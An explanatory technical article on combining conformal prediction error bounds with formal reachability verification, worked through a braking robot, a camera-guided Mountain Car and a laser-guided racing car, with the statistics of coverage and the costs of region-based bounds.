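# Combining conformal error bounds with formal verification to claim a system is safe with a stated probability

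## What a conformal bound says, what a verifier proves, and how they combine

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses errors measured on held-out data to compute a bound that a new error will fall within with a chosen probability. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually by computer, to establish that a system meets a requirement in every case its model allows. Engineers have begun to combine the two for machines in which one part is a neural network, such as a car or an aircraft that works out its position from camera images. Nobody can prove such a network correct, because nobody can specify exactly what a camera will record in front of an arbitrary scene. But engineers can measure the network's errors, bound them statistically, and then prove that the rest of the machine stays safe as long as the bound holds. The result is a claim that the system is "safe with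 probability at least 1 − δ", where delta (δ) is a small number the engineer chooses.

A robot driving towards a wall illustrates how such a claim is made. It starts 5 metres away and moves in a straight line at 2 metres per second. Ten times a second, a neural network estimates the distance to the wall from a camera image. The first time the estimate is 1.5 metres or less, the robot brakes and keeps braking until it stops, which takes exactly 1 metre. The robot is safe if it stops before reaching the wall. With a perfect network, it would always stop with at least 30 centimetres to spare, because it travels 20 centimetres between estimates. We still need to know how much of that margin the network's error uses up, and how often.

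### Nineteen test drives

Suppose the engineers train the network, freeze it, and then drive the robot at walls another 19 times with a laser rangefinder recording the true distance. For each run they record the largest gap between the estimated and true distance. This gap is called a nonconformity score, or "score" for short, and the 19 runs are the calibration set. Say the largest of the 19 scores is 27 centimetres. Then the error will stay within 27 centimetres throughout the next run of the same kind with probability at least 95%.

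This follows from the ranks of the scores alone. If nothing sets the new run apart from the other 19, each of the 20 scores is equally likely to be the largest, so the new score exceeds all the old ones 5% of the time.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), gives the general rule. With the n calibration scores sorted from smallest to largest, the error bound η (eta) is the score with rank p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The new score is at most η exactly when it is among the p smallest of all n + 1 scores. Every rank from 1 to n + 1 is equally likely, so this happens with probability p/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − δ because p is rounded up. Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, it also cannot exceed 1 − δ + 1/(n + 1), so the rule is only slightly conservative.

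For n = 19 and δ = 0.05, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, which is the largest score. With 18 runs, the formula still gives a rank of 19, but there are only 18 scores, so the bound is infinite. The bound is finite only if n is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is why the low failure probabilities that aviation authorities want require so much data.

"Nothing sets the new run apart" means that the scores are exchangeable, so reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Runs drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent draws, such as cards dealt from a shuffled deck. Nineteen runs in daylight followed by one at dusk are not exchangeable. Images within a run can depend on one another to any degree, because the whole run is reduced to one score. This means n is the number of runs, so ten thousand images from 19 runs give only 19 scores.

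Freezing the network before calibration matters for the same reason. A network usually does better on the images it was trained on, so their scores would tend to be small, and a new image's score would no longer be equally likely to take any rank among them. The method is called split conformal prediction because it keeps training and calibration data separate. Full conformal prediction needs no split, but it retrains the model for every candidate answer, and verification work rarely uses it.

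The argument does not require a good network. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds however bad the model is, but may be useless. For the robot, a poor network produces a large η. If η were 2 metres, for example, the verifier could not prove that the robot stops before the wall.

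The 95% is also an average over the kinds of run that occur, which statisticians call marginal coverage. If one wall in 20 is made of glass and the network misjudges every glass wall, the bound can fail every time the robot meets glass and still hold in 95% of runs. Lindemann and colleagues report that no method can guarantee the stated coverage separately for every input without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs.

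### What a verifier does with the bound

A verifier takes a model of a system, a requirement and a list of assumptions, and tries to prove that no behaviour within the assumptions breaks the requirement. For things that move, the proof is usually about the reachable set. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) defines this as all the states the system can be in at time t, starting from any state in a given initial set and under any disturbance in a given set. The exact set can seldom be computed, so verifiers compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the system cannot be in an unsafe state at time t, provided the assumptions hold.

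The example is small enough to work by hand, assuming that the error never exceeds η. The last estimate before the braking signal was above 1.5 metres, so the true distance at that moment was more than 1.5 − η. The robot moves 20 centimetres closer by the next reading and another metre while braking, so it stops more than 0.3 − η metres from the wall. Any η up to 30 centimetres is therefore safe. With η = 27 centimetres, and the same reasoning for estimates that are too short, the reachable set of resting places is the interval between 3 and 77 centimetres from the wall.

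The proof does not use probability. It allows the error to take any value within the bound at every reading, including the worst one, so it covers even sequences of errors that no real camera would produce.

Real systems need software for this step, and the software has limits. A sound verifier answers "yes" only when the property holds, and a complete one also answers "yes" whenever it holds. Lindemann and colleagues point out that verifying even a simple feedforward network is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm handles all cases efficiently as the network grows. Complete methods therefore scale poorly. Incomplete methods are faster, but they rely on over-approximations and so fail to verify some safe systems. If the control loop includes a camera, the difficulty starts before verification, because there is usually no usable formula for how a scene becomes pixels.

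The proof therefore replaces the network with a guarantee about its error. This guarantee is one half of an assume-guarantee contract, which states that a component delivers its guarantee whenever its assumption about the other components holds. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) works through contracts for a car's automatic emergency brake, an example close to the robot and its wall. The perception system guarantees a distance accurate to within a stated bound. The controller guarantees full braking when the distance it receives is below a danger threshold, and the brakes guarantee a certain loss of speed under full braking. A machine-checked proof must then show that these three guarantees together keep the car from hitting the one in front.

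Vin and colleagues also show that a contract can rest on different evidence in different conditions. Their car takes the median of three distance sensors: a radar guaranteed by its maker to be accurate when the vehicle ahead is wide enough, a laser guaranteed to be accurate when there is no rain or snow, and a learned camera system with no guarantee. Where both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, which proves that the median is accurate too. They simulate only the remaining conditions and get a stronger result than they would by testing the whole car as a single black box with the same amount of computing. They do not use conformal prediction, but the contract would have the same form if a conformal bound replaced the simulation estimate.

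### The composition rule

Write E for the event that the error stays within η for the whole run, and S for the event that the run is safe. The verifier has shown that every run in E is also in S. No event can be less likely than one that it contains, so P(S) ≥ P(E). Conformal prediction supplies P(E) ≥ 1 − δ. Put together:

P(safe) ≥ P(error within η for the whole run) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is the composite claim, which completes the proof. For the robot, η is 27 centimetres and the proof holds for any value up to 30 centimetres, so the robot stops before the wall with probability at least 95%.

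The words "for the whole run" carry more weight than they seem to. Had the engineers calibrated on single images, they would have a bound that holds for each reading with probability 95%. The robot takes about 18 readings on its way to the braking point, and in the worst case as many as nine runs in ten could then contain a violation somewhere. The verifier's assumption covers every reading, so the score must too. The other assumptions in the proof count as certain. If the floor is wet and braking takes 1.4 metres, E no longer implies S, and the 95% goes with it. (A chance of brake failure can enter the sum as a further probability, in the same way as the errors of further learned components.)

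Lindemann and colleagues give a worked example of the same rule in which a planner replaces the verifier. A simulated robot must pass within 0.6 of two landmarks, at time steps 5 and 15, with probability at least 95%, and it knows the landmarks' positions only from noisy sensors. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors, and C is the conformal bound on that score. The planner looks for a path that passes within 0.6 − C of the measured positions. By the triangle inequality, any such path passes within 0.6 of the true positions whenever both sensor errors are at most C. They repeated the calibration 500 times for each of three calibration set sizes, 100, 500 and 1,000, and the bound held in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of the trials, respectively. The 94.7% result is below 95% by less than the sampling noise of 500 trials, about one percentage point.

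A composite claim of 95% is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and the actual crash rate can be far below one in 20 runs. The exact probability of safety is P(E) plus the probability that the bound fails and the run is safe anyway, and the rule drops that second term. For the robot, the second term may be most of the remaining 5%. An estimate that is too short only makes the robot stop early, so if half the violations are of this kind, the probability of safety is at least 97.5%. An error of 40 centimetres at a distance of 4 metres violates the bound but doesn't affect braking, because neither 3.6 nor 4.4 metres is near the braking threshold. The only violations that can cause a crash are overestimates of the distance made just as the robot should be braking, and even after some of those it stops short of the wall. How far the true probability exceeds 95% depends on how closely the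 real errors match the worst case.

The announced probability can also be too high, because engineers announce a claim only if the proof succeeds. For the robot, that requires η to be at most 30 centimetres, and small values of η come disproportionately from lucky calibration sets. Suppose the error stays within 30 centimetres in only 90% of runs. All 19 calibration scores will then fall within 30 centimetres with probability 0.9 to the power of 19, about 14%, and in those cases the engineers announce 95% when the proof supports only 90%. This does not contradict the conformal guarantee, which averages over all calibration sets, including the other 86%, where η is too large, the proof fails and no claim is announced. But anyone relying on the claim wants to know about the one calibration set that was used.

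### Two layers of probability

So far, the 95% has covered randomness in both which runs ended up in the calibration set and what happens on the next run. After calibration, η is fixed, and the next error stays within it with some definite probability, called the coverage of that bound. This coverage is unknown, but its distribution over possible calibration sets is known exactly.

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives a short proof that the coverage follows a Beta distribution. The coverage is F(η), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the scores, so F(x) is the probability of a score of at most x. If the runs are independent and F is continuous, applying F to each calibration score gives n independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and F(η) is the p-th smallest of them. The p-th smallest of n such draws follows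 a Beta distribution with parameters p and n + 1 − p. Since p = n + 1 − l, where l = ⌊(n + 1)δ⌋, the coverage follows Beta(n + 1 − l, l). The proof needs independence, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

If n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, then l = 50, the bound is the 951st smallest score, and the coverage follows a Beta(951, 50) distribution. Its mean is 95.0% and its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. For 90% of calibration sets, the coverage is between roughly 93.8% and 96.1%. The table compares this with smaller calibration sets at the same δ.

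| Calibration runs | Rank of the score used as bound | Mean coverage | One calibration set in 20 gives coverage below | Chance that coverage is below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 38% |
| 100 | 96 | 95.0% | 91.1% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 951 | 95.0% | 93.8% | 48% |

The mean is the same in every row, and *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) stresses that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean. How often a calibration set turns out badly depends on the lower tail. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) notes that the marginal guarantee is valid for any n, but that a larger calibration set is still better because the coverage then lies closer to 1 − δ. With more data, the chance of falling short of 95% (last column) rises towards a half, but the size of the shortfall decreases.

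Someone who has to approve one particular robot will want a different guarantee: with confidence 1 − β over the draw of the calibration set, the bound computed from that set fails with probability at most δ. This is training-conditional coverage (Lindemann and colleagues call it calibration conditional). The Beta distribution determines which calibration score the engineer must use. For δ and β both at 5% and n = 1,000, it is the 962nd smallest instead of the 951st, a modest increase. A simpler formula in the survey, based on Hoeffding's inequality, requires the 990th, which gives a larger η and makes the proof harder. The stricter guarantee makes more difference when the calibration set is small. The largest of n scores has coverage below 95% with probability 0.95 to the power of n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. A 95% bound therefore needs at least 19 runs if the guarantee is an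 average over calibration sets, and 59 if it must hold with 95% confidence for the particular set used.

The composition rule also applies to the stronger statement, so with confidence 1 − β, the robot in question is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The trap described in the previous section is also much less of a problem, because the chance of announcing a claim based on a bound that fails more often than δ is now at most β, however the engineers decide whether to announce. Vin and colleagues imagine a regulator who sets the standard in these terms, requiring a minimum distance "in at least y% of cases with z confidence", and a real one seems unlikely to accept less.

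### Counting failures

A more direct statistic exists. Fix a criterion in advance, run the system N times, count k failures, and ask how high the true failure rate could be. The criterion can be a crash, or an error above a fixed η. If the true rate is e, the probability of seeing at most k failures is the binomial sum

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(N, j) · eʲ · (1 − e)ᴺ⁻ʲ,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of N. The upper bound at confidence 1 − β is the largest e for which this sum is still at least β. Any higher rate would have made so few failures too unlikely. The bound goes by the name of Clopper and Pearson, and it is exact in that it uses no approximation for large N. After no failures in 1,000 runs it is 0.30% at 95% confidence, and after five failures it is 1.05%. With k = 0 the formula shortens to 1 − β^(1/N), and setting that to 5% leads back to the 59 runs.

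This happens because both methods rely on the same beta distribution. Dietrich and colleagues write the binomial bound as a quantile of Beta(k + 1, N − k), which is also the distribution of the failure probability of a conformal bound placed so that exactly k of N calibration scores lie above it. In conformal prediction, the engineer fixes the rank beforehand and the data determine η, while in the count, the engineer fixes η, or the definition of a crash, and the data determine k.

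Mixing the two is an error that Dietrich and colleagues say they found in earlier published work. If an engineer looks at the number of violations first and then picks δ to match, δ depends on the data and the conformal guarantee no longer applies. Requiring the guarantee to hold for all N + 1 possible values of k at once fixes this, but it means dividing β by N + 1. For no violations in 1,000 runs, that raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.99%, so the binomial bound is the better choice from the start for anyone who wants to count violations.

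### Where the combination came from, and who wants it

Conformal prediction came into verification from statistics, where Vladimir Vovk, Glenn Shafer and others had introduced it as a general way to quantify the uncertainty of predictions. According to the survey by Lindemann and colleagues, its first use in reachability analysis was to give a guarantee for a learned predictor of whether a trajectory from a given starting state would be safe. This gives a probability, but no set of states that a further proof could use. Later groups computed reachable sets for a neural network that imitates the unknown system, and used conformal prediction to bound the difference between the network and the system. Others applied conformal prediction to perception. They calibrated an estimator at many grid points in the state space and extended the bounds to the points in between, assuming that neither the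 sensor nor the estimator changes too abruptly.

In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues mostly argue for statistics as a lightweight replacement for model-based verification, which they consider too slow or too conservative for most learned systems. The composite claim is a compromise that keeps the proof for the parts with a trustworthy model, such as brakes and equations of motion, and uses data for the part without one. Lindemann and colleagues still list controllers with end-to-end guarantees under learned perception as an open problem. One reason they give is that the controller's actions influence what the camera records next, so a controller designed around the bound can shift the errors that the bound was based on.

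*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems in general should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification relative to the model. For the robot, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the error bound, the specification is to stop before the wall, and the verifier is the half-page argument above. Conformal prediction supplies the error bound, which nobody could have derived from physics. Using it makes the guarantee probabilistic and dependent on future runs resembling the calibration runs. Lindemann presented the method in a talk for the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, titled *Verifiable AI-Enabled Autonomous Systems with Conformal Prediction*.

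*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists among its research directions systems that meet their specification "with a probability that can be guaranteed" and methods for building systems out of smaller verified components. A position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), argues for probabilistic contracts for agents built on large language models, in which each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. Researchers closer to cars and aircraft are more cautious about how developed the theory is. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) identifies the central scientific problem as combining evidence about single components into a defensible claim about the whole system, and calls for a stronger theory of assume-guarantee reasoning when perception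 is only probably correct.

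## A car driven by camera images: bounding the perception error, then computing where the car can go

The example of the robot driving at a wall used a single error bound for the whole run. A single bound is wasteful when a network is accurate in some places and poor in others, because the proof has to allow for the worst error everywhere. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) computes a separate bound for each part of the state space, then uses a verification program to work out where the car can go. It does this for two cars, one with a camera and one with a laser scanner. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) had introduced the idea earlier that year, with the camera car only.

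The camera car comes from Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must first back up the left hill to gather speed. Positions run from −1.2 to 0.6, the goal is at 0.45, and the car starts at rest somewhere between −0.55 and −0.45. At each time step, its position p and velocity v change as follows, where u is the thrust, between −1 and 1:

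new p = p + v

new v = v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p)

A small neural network, the controller, chooses the thrust from the car's position and velocity. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues had already proved in *Verisig* (2018) that this controller gets the car up the hill when it receives the true values. In the new experiment, a second network estimates the position from a 400 × 600 pixel greyscale image. The velocity comes directly from the simulator because, as Waite and colleagues explain, a single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving. The final probability therefore doesn't account for any error in measuring velocity.

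The position network was trained on sharp images with varying contrast. In the experiment, the simulator blurs every image by overlaying two fainter copies, shifted slightly left and right. The network then makes large errors on some stretches of the track and small ones on others. Geng and colleagues present this as a test under distribution shift, but the calibration runs contain the same blur as the test runs, so the shift is between training and calibration. Conformal prediction doesn't require those two to be similar. A different blur during use would break exchangeability, and the experiment doesn't cover that case.

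### True value plus error

Write x for the state of the car, g(x) for the quantity that the network estimates (here, the position) and y for the estimate. Geng and colleagues replace the camera and the network with the equation

y = g(x) + e.

This assumes nothing, because e is the difference between the estimate and the truth. The proof needs only a bound on the size of e, which includes the effects of the lens, the blur and the variation among millions of possible images. The idea comes from control theory. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) treated a camera and its network as one noisy sensor and designed controllers that tolerate the noise.

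The abstraction loses some information. A real network makes nearly the same error on nearly identical images, but the proof can't use that fact.

An alternative is to include a model of the camera in the verification. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, train a small network to generate the camera image from the state and physical conditions such as lighting. They verify the whole loop, including the images, for every condition in a stated range. On an emergency-braking problem with colour images, which nobody had verified before, they classify more than 80% of the state space as either safe or unsafe. The result involves no probability, but they point out that it holds for the real system only to the extent that the generated images are faithful. A conformal bound on e needs no model of the images,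 but it does need runs in which someone has recorded the true position.

The University of Florida laboratory that took part in this work has also applied conformal prediction one step later in the loop, to controllers that turn images directly into commands. These controllers never output a position, so there is no g(x) to compare with.

### One bound for each stretch of track

In Mountain Car, the engineers cut the track into M regions and split the allowed failure probability δ, here 5%, into shares δ₁, …, δ_M that add up to δ. Each calibration run has one score per region, which is the largest error the network made across all the car's visits to that region. The bound η_i for region i is the score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ_i)⌉ among that region's scores, by the rule for a single bound.

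The probability that a new run ever has an error above η_i while the car is in region i is therefore at most δ_i. Proposition 4.1 of the paper combines these statements to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error at every step of the run stays within the bound for the car's current region. The regions cover the whole state space, so if the error exceeds its bound at some step, at least one region's bound has failed. By the union bound, the probability that any of the M bounds fails is at most δ₁ + … + δ_M = δ, whether or not the failures are independent.

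Some runs never enter a given region, so they cannot violate its bound. Geng and colleagues describe computing each region's scores from only the runs that enter it, which is valid but cautious. If 40% of runs enter a region, and its bound fails in at most δ_i of those, it fails in at most 0.4δ_i of all runs.

Every additional region makes the shares smaller and pushes the bounds towards the worst runs in the data. With 1,500 calibration runs that all pass through every region, the bound for a single region is the 1,426th smallest score. With three regions and equal shares, each bound is the 1,476th smallest score, and with seven it is the 1,491st, which leaves only nine runs above it. With more than 75 regions, the bounds would be infinite.

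Whether dividing the track into regions is worth this drawback depends on where the boundaries are. Waite and colleagues first tried regions of equal length. With one region for the whole track, the reachable set of positions grew to a width of 0.939, more than half the track's length of 1.8. Four equal regions reduced the width to 0.230, but five gave 0.520, presumably because the boundaries no longer separated the stretches where perception was good from those where it was bad.

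A genetic algorithm therefore places the cuts. In the later paper, it starts with 1,000 random partitions. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the better half and refills the population with recombined and randomly altered copies. A partition scores well if its error bounds are small where the car spends most of its time. Each time step counts a tenth less than the one before, because an earlier error has longer to grow. The regions' shares can be equal, or the algorithm can choose them too. A larger share lowers a region's bound, which helps most where a few runs have much larger errors than the rest.

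The algorithm chooses the partition using 500 of the 2,000 runs set aside for calibration, and the bounds come from the other 1,500. If it chose the partition using the same 1,500 runs as the bounds, it would try some 50,000 partitions and keep one in which those runs happened to have small scores. For instance, it might shift a cut slightly so that one run's worst error fell into a region whose bound was already high. New runs would tend to have larger scores, so the partition, like the network, has to be final before calibration.

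### From error bounds to reachable sets

The verifier now computes a reachable set for each step, assuming that the car can start anywhere in the initial set and that the error never exceeds the bound for the region the car is in. By Theorem 4.2, a new run stays inside these sets at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. If a run leaves them, the error must have exceeded its bound at some earlier step, because the sets contain every state that errors within the bounds could lead to. By Proposition 4.1, the probability of this is at most δ. This argument applies the composition rule again, with a sequence of sets instead of a stopping distance.

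Geng and colleagues compute the sets with Verisig, a program that Ivanov and colleagues built for machines with neural controllers. Verisig describes a machine as a hybrid system, which follows fixed equations within a "mode" and can jump between modes. Each jump has a guard, the condition that allows it, and a reset, which changes the variables when the jump occurs. A controller network fits this format if its neurons use the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). As t goes from 0 to 1, σ(tz) goes from ½ to σ(z), changing at the rate zσ(tz)(1 − σ(tz)). Verisig can therefore treat each layer of the network as a mode in which the neurons follow a differential equation for one unit of artificial time.

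Geng and colleagues apply the conformal bounds η_i at the step where the car's position is passed to the controller. For each region, they add a jump with the guard "the car is in region i" and a reset that replaces the position p with the interval from p − η_i to p + η_i. The controller's modes then produce every thrust that an estimate in this interval could cause, and the equations of motion determine the next reachable set from these thrusts.

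This step also requires a lot of computation. The reachable set is a range of positions, and eventually it spans a cut. The error bound might be, say, 0.01 on one side and 0.05 on the other, so Verisig has to follow the two cases as separate branches. Each branch may span a cut again later, so the number of branches can grow exponentially.

Waite and colleagues delete a branch as redundant when its set lies entirely inside another branch's set. With seven regions, this cut the average computing time for each small piece of the initial set from 11,605 to 5,249 seconds without changing the size of the reachable sets. Geng and colleagues go further and limit the number of branches to B. When there are more, a clustering algorithm sorts them into B groups by the midpoints of their sets, and Verisig replaces each group with one set that contains all the sets in the group.

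Verisig stores each reachable set as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. To build this enclosing set, they average the polynomials in the group and widen the interval until it covers the largest deviation of any member from the average. The proof remains valid because the merged set still contains every reachable state. But it also contains states that none of the branches could reach, and the next step has to account for them too.

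### Bounds that depend on time

Geng and colleagues compare their regions with a method that lets the error bound vary over time. The obvious way to vary it is to calibrate each of the 90 steps separately, with a ninetieth of δ for each. At δ = 5%, a finite bound would then require at least 1,799 calibration runs, and each bound would be among the largest errors in the data.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid dividing δ. They give each step t a weight w_t and define the score of a run as

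R = max(w₁R₁, …, w_T R_T),

where R_t is the error at step t and T is the number of steps. Conformal prediction gives a bound C on this one score. If R is at most C, then w_t R_t is at most C for every t, and so the error at step t is at most C/w_t, for all steps at once. The probability that this holds is at least 1 − δ, however long the run is.

With equal weights, the steps with the largest errors would determine the bound for all the others. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore look for the weights, adding up to one, that make C as small as possible. They rewrite this search as a linear complementarity program, a type of optimization problem with efficient solvers, and run it on separate data for the same reason that Geng and colleagues choose their regions that way. In a test on predicted pedestrian paths with 20 steps and a target of 95%, the weighted bounds held in 95.6% of runs on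 average. Bounds from dividing δ among the steps held in more than 99%, so they were larger than necessary. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) similarly uses a single score per run to bound the error at each step and in each coordinate, and widens the reachable sets of a learned model by these bounds.

In Mountain Car, the time step is a poor predictor of the error because runs from different starting points pass through the same blurry stretch at different steps. A time-based bound therefore has to be large at every step when some run might be in that stretch. But all states at a given step share the same bound, so the reachable set never has to branch.

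### What the regions gained in Mountain Car

The experiment used 4,000 runs of 90 steps each, 2,000 for choosing and calibrating the bounds and 2,000 for testing them. The table shows some of the results. "Total size" is the sum of the widths of the reachable sets over all 90 steps.

| Error bounds | Total size | Largest width at any step | Verification time (hours) | Test runs within the bounds |
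|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 regions, equal shares | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256.0 | 95.2% |
| 7 regions, optimized shares | 4.362 | 0.114 | 282.7 | 94.8% |
| 4 regions, equal shares | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107.3 | 95.4% |
| 3 regions, optimized shares | 6.016 | 0.202 | 99.5 | 96.1% |
| 2 regions, equal shares | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116.4 | 95.1% |
| Time weights from 200 runs | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48.4 | 94.2% |
| Time weights from 100 runs | 6.611 | 0.225 | 49.1 | 95.3% |

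With seven regions, the reachable sets are 21% smaller in total than with the best time-based bounds, but they take more than five times as much computing time. The hours are presumably summed over the 200 pieces of the initial set that ran in parallel. Optimizing the shares made hardly any difference here.

The advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. Waite and colleagues compared their regions only with time weights from 100 runs, and three regions were enough to beat those. Beating the weights from 200 runs takes four. The total size with time weights is 5.698 from 50 runs, 6.611 from 100, 6.219 from 150 and 5.508 from 200, whereas it would fall steadily if more data always gave better weights. The choice of runs seems to move the baseline by nearly as much as the gap between the two methods, and Geng and colleagues report only one result for each setting. Picking the best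 of twelve partitions after seeing all their reachable sets also favours lucky calibration sets, just as announcing a claim only when the proof succeeds does. An engineer who wants a single claim should fix the number of regions beforehand.

The 95% may not apply to the computed widths. The calibration runs start anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45, but Waite and colleagues computed the widths for starts between −0.51 and −0.49, the middle fifth of that range. The largest widths for equal shares are identical in the two papers, so the same seems to be true of the table above. If bounds fail in 5% of all runs, they could fail in as many as 25% of the runs from the middle fifth, if all the failures start there. This is plausible because Waite and colleagues give one fixed blur setting for all images, and if nothing else varies, the starting position determines the whole run. For seven regions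 and for the time-based bounds, they also plot reachable sets from the full range of starts, and the 95% does apply to those sets.

### Reading the test coverage

Several figures in the table's last column are below 95%, the lowest being 94.2%. This doesn't refute the guarantee, because the guarantee is an average over calibration sets and each row shows only one calibration set and one test set. Angelopoulos and Bates work out how much such a figure should vary. Coverage differs between calibration sets, and the limited number of test runs adds binomial noise. The row with 94.2% has 1,800 calibration runs and 2,000 test runs, which gives a combined standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. A correct method would give a result this low about one time in eight. A result of 92% would point to a mistake in the implementation or to runs that are not exchangeable.

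Angelopoulos and Bates recommend repeating the split into calibration and test data many times and checking the average, which should be much closer to 95%. Cleaveland and colleagues did this with 100 splits. Geng and colleagues report no such average.

The percentages count the runs in which the network's error stayed within its bounds, not the runs in which the car reached the top of the hill or stayed inside the reachable sets. By Theorem 4.2, a run that respects the bounds also stays inside the sets, but a run that violates the bounds may stay inside them too. The test therefore checks only the statistical half of the composite claim. The other half depends on the proof, which requires the equations of motion and Verisig to be correct. The same 2,000 runs could also have been used to count directly how often the car succeeded.

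For Mountain Car, Geng and colleagues claim that the car stays within a certain tube of states with probability at least 95%. This is not yet a safety claim, because they compare the sizes of the reachable sets and do not name any states that the car must avoid. It would become one if someone checked that the tube contains no dangerous states.

### A racing car and its distance from the wall

The second car gives a result of that kind. It is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner between walls, guided by 21 laser distance readings. A neural network and a particle filter estimate the car's distance from a reference path and the angle between its heading and that path. The particle filter tracks 2,000 guesses about where the car is and gives more weight to those that fit the readings. The controller adds the distance and the angle, then steers 15 degrees left or right depending on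 the sign of the sum. Each run lasts 50 steps, or five seconds.

The particle filter uses earlier readings, so its error at one step depends on them. The error bound still holds, because each run gives only one score per region. Geng and colleagues collect the runs using the same controller they later verify.

The regions are now rectangles on the floor plan. Geng and colleagues used 1,000 runs to choose them, 1,000 to calibrate and 2,000 to test. With nine regions and optimized shares, the reachable sets cover 2.456 square metres and stay at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls. The combined claim is that, with probability at least 95%, the car stays at least this far from the walls for the whole five seconds, provided that it starts in the verified set and moves as the equations assume, without its tyres slipping.

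The time-based bounds do almost as well. Their smallest total area is 2.469 square metres and their best distance from the wall is 19.99 centimetres, so the regions improve on them by about half a percent in area and one centimetre in distance. With only two cuts, the regions do worse than the time-based bounds, with distances of 16.0 to 16.6 centimetres. These results suggest that state-dependent bounds help when errors depend on position as strongly as they do with the artificial blur, and make little difference otherwise.

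The two methods take similar computing time because most of the branching comes from the controller. Whenever the sum of the two estimates could be either positive or negative, Verisig has to follow both possibilities, the car steering hard left and the car steering hard right. The limit on branches matters much more here than in Mountain Car, where the count never reached the limit of 300. The next table shows the limit's effect with the nine regions.

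| Maximum number of branches | Time (hours) | Closest distance to a wall (cm) | Area of the reachable sets (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49.3 | 8.99 | 3.885 |
| 50 | 73.7 | 19.92 | 3.063 |
| 100 | 109.4 | 20.95 | 2.614 |
| 300 | 212.5 | 20.95 | 2.456 |
| 500 | 335.8 | 20.95 | 2.446 |

Above 100 branches, more computing shrinks the sets but doesn't change the distance from the wall. The car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, when there are still few branches to merge. Most merging happens later, where the car has more room. An engineer who only wants to know whether the car hits the wall could stop at 100 branches and save half the time.

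In the tests, the regional bounds held in 96.6% to 97.7% of runs, well above the target. Geng and colleagues suspect that the excess comes from the union bound, which adds up the regions' shares of δ as if no run ever violated two bounds at once. The errors are largest near the corner, and a run with bad estimates there may violate the bounds of several neighbouring regions. In Mountain Car the coverage is close to 95%, so such overlaps must be rare. Geng and colleagues suggest applying the method of Cleaveland and colleagues to regions instead of time steps. Each run would then have a single score, the largest weighted error over all regions, and δ would not need to be divided.

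### Places that no calibration run visited

Four cuts in one direction and three in the other divide the floor plan into 20 rectangles, but the racing car has only nine regions because no run in the data used to choose them entered the other 11 rectangles. Many of these presumably lie behind the walls. Verisig still needs an error bound for all of them, because a reachable set is larger than the true range of positions and may extend into places where the car never goes. Geng and colleagues merge each empty rectangle into whichever neighbouring region has the lowest bound.

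The 95% guarantee still holds as long as the engineers decide which rectangles to merge before they calibrate. If a new run enters the empty rectangle and has a large error there, it violates the merged region's bound, and the share δ_i already allows for that. Such runs are also rare, because at most one of 1,001 exchangeable runs can be the only one to visit a given rectangle. The chance that the new run enters it when none of the 1,000 calibration runs did is therefore at most 1 in 1,001.

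But the bound does not limit how large the error would be if the car did get there. The network might be wrong by metres in that rectangle, and neither the calibration nor the test would reveal it. If the car starts somewhere else, or another car pushes it off its path, no data support the bound borrowed from the neighbouring region, and taking the lowest one available is the least cautious choice. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the related point that conformal sets in general contain a new sample with the stated probability but need not come close to the full reachable set.

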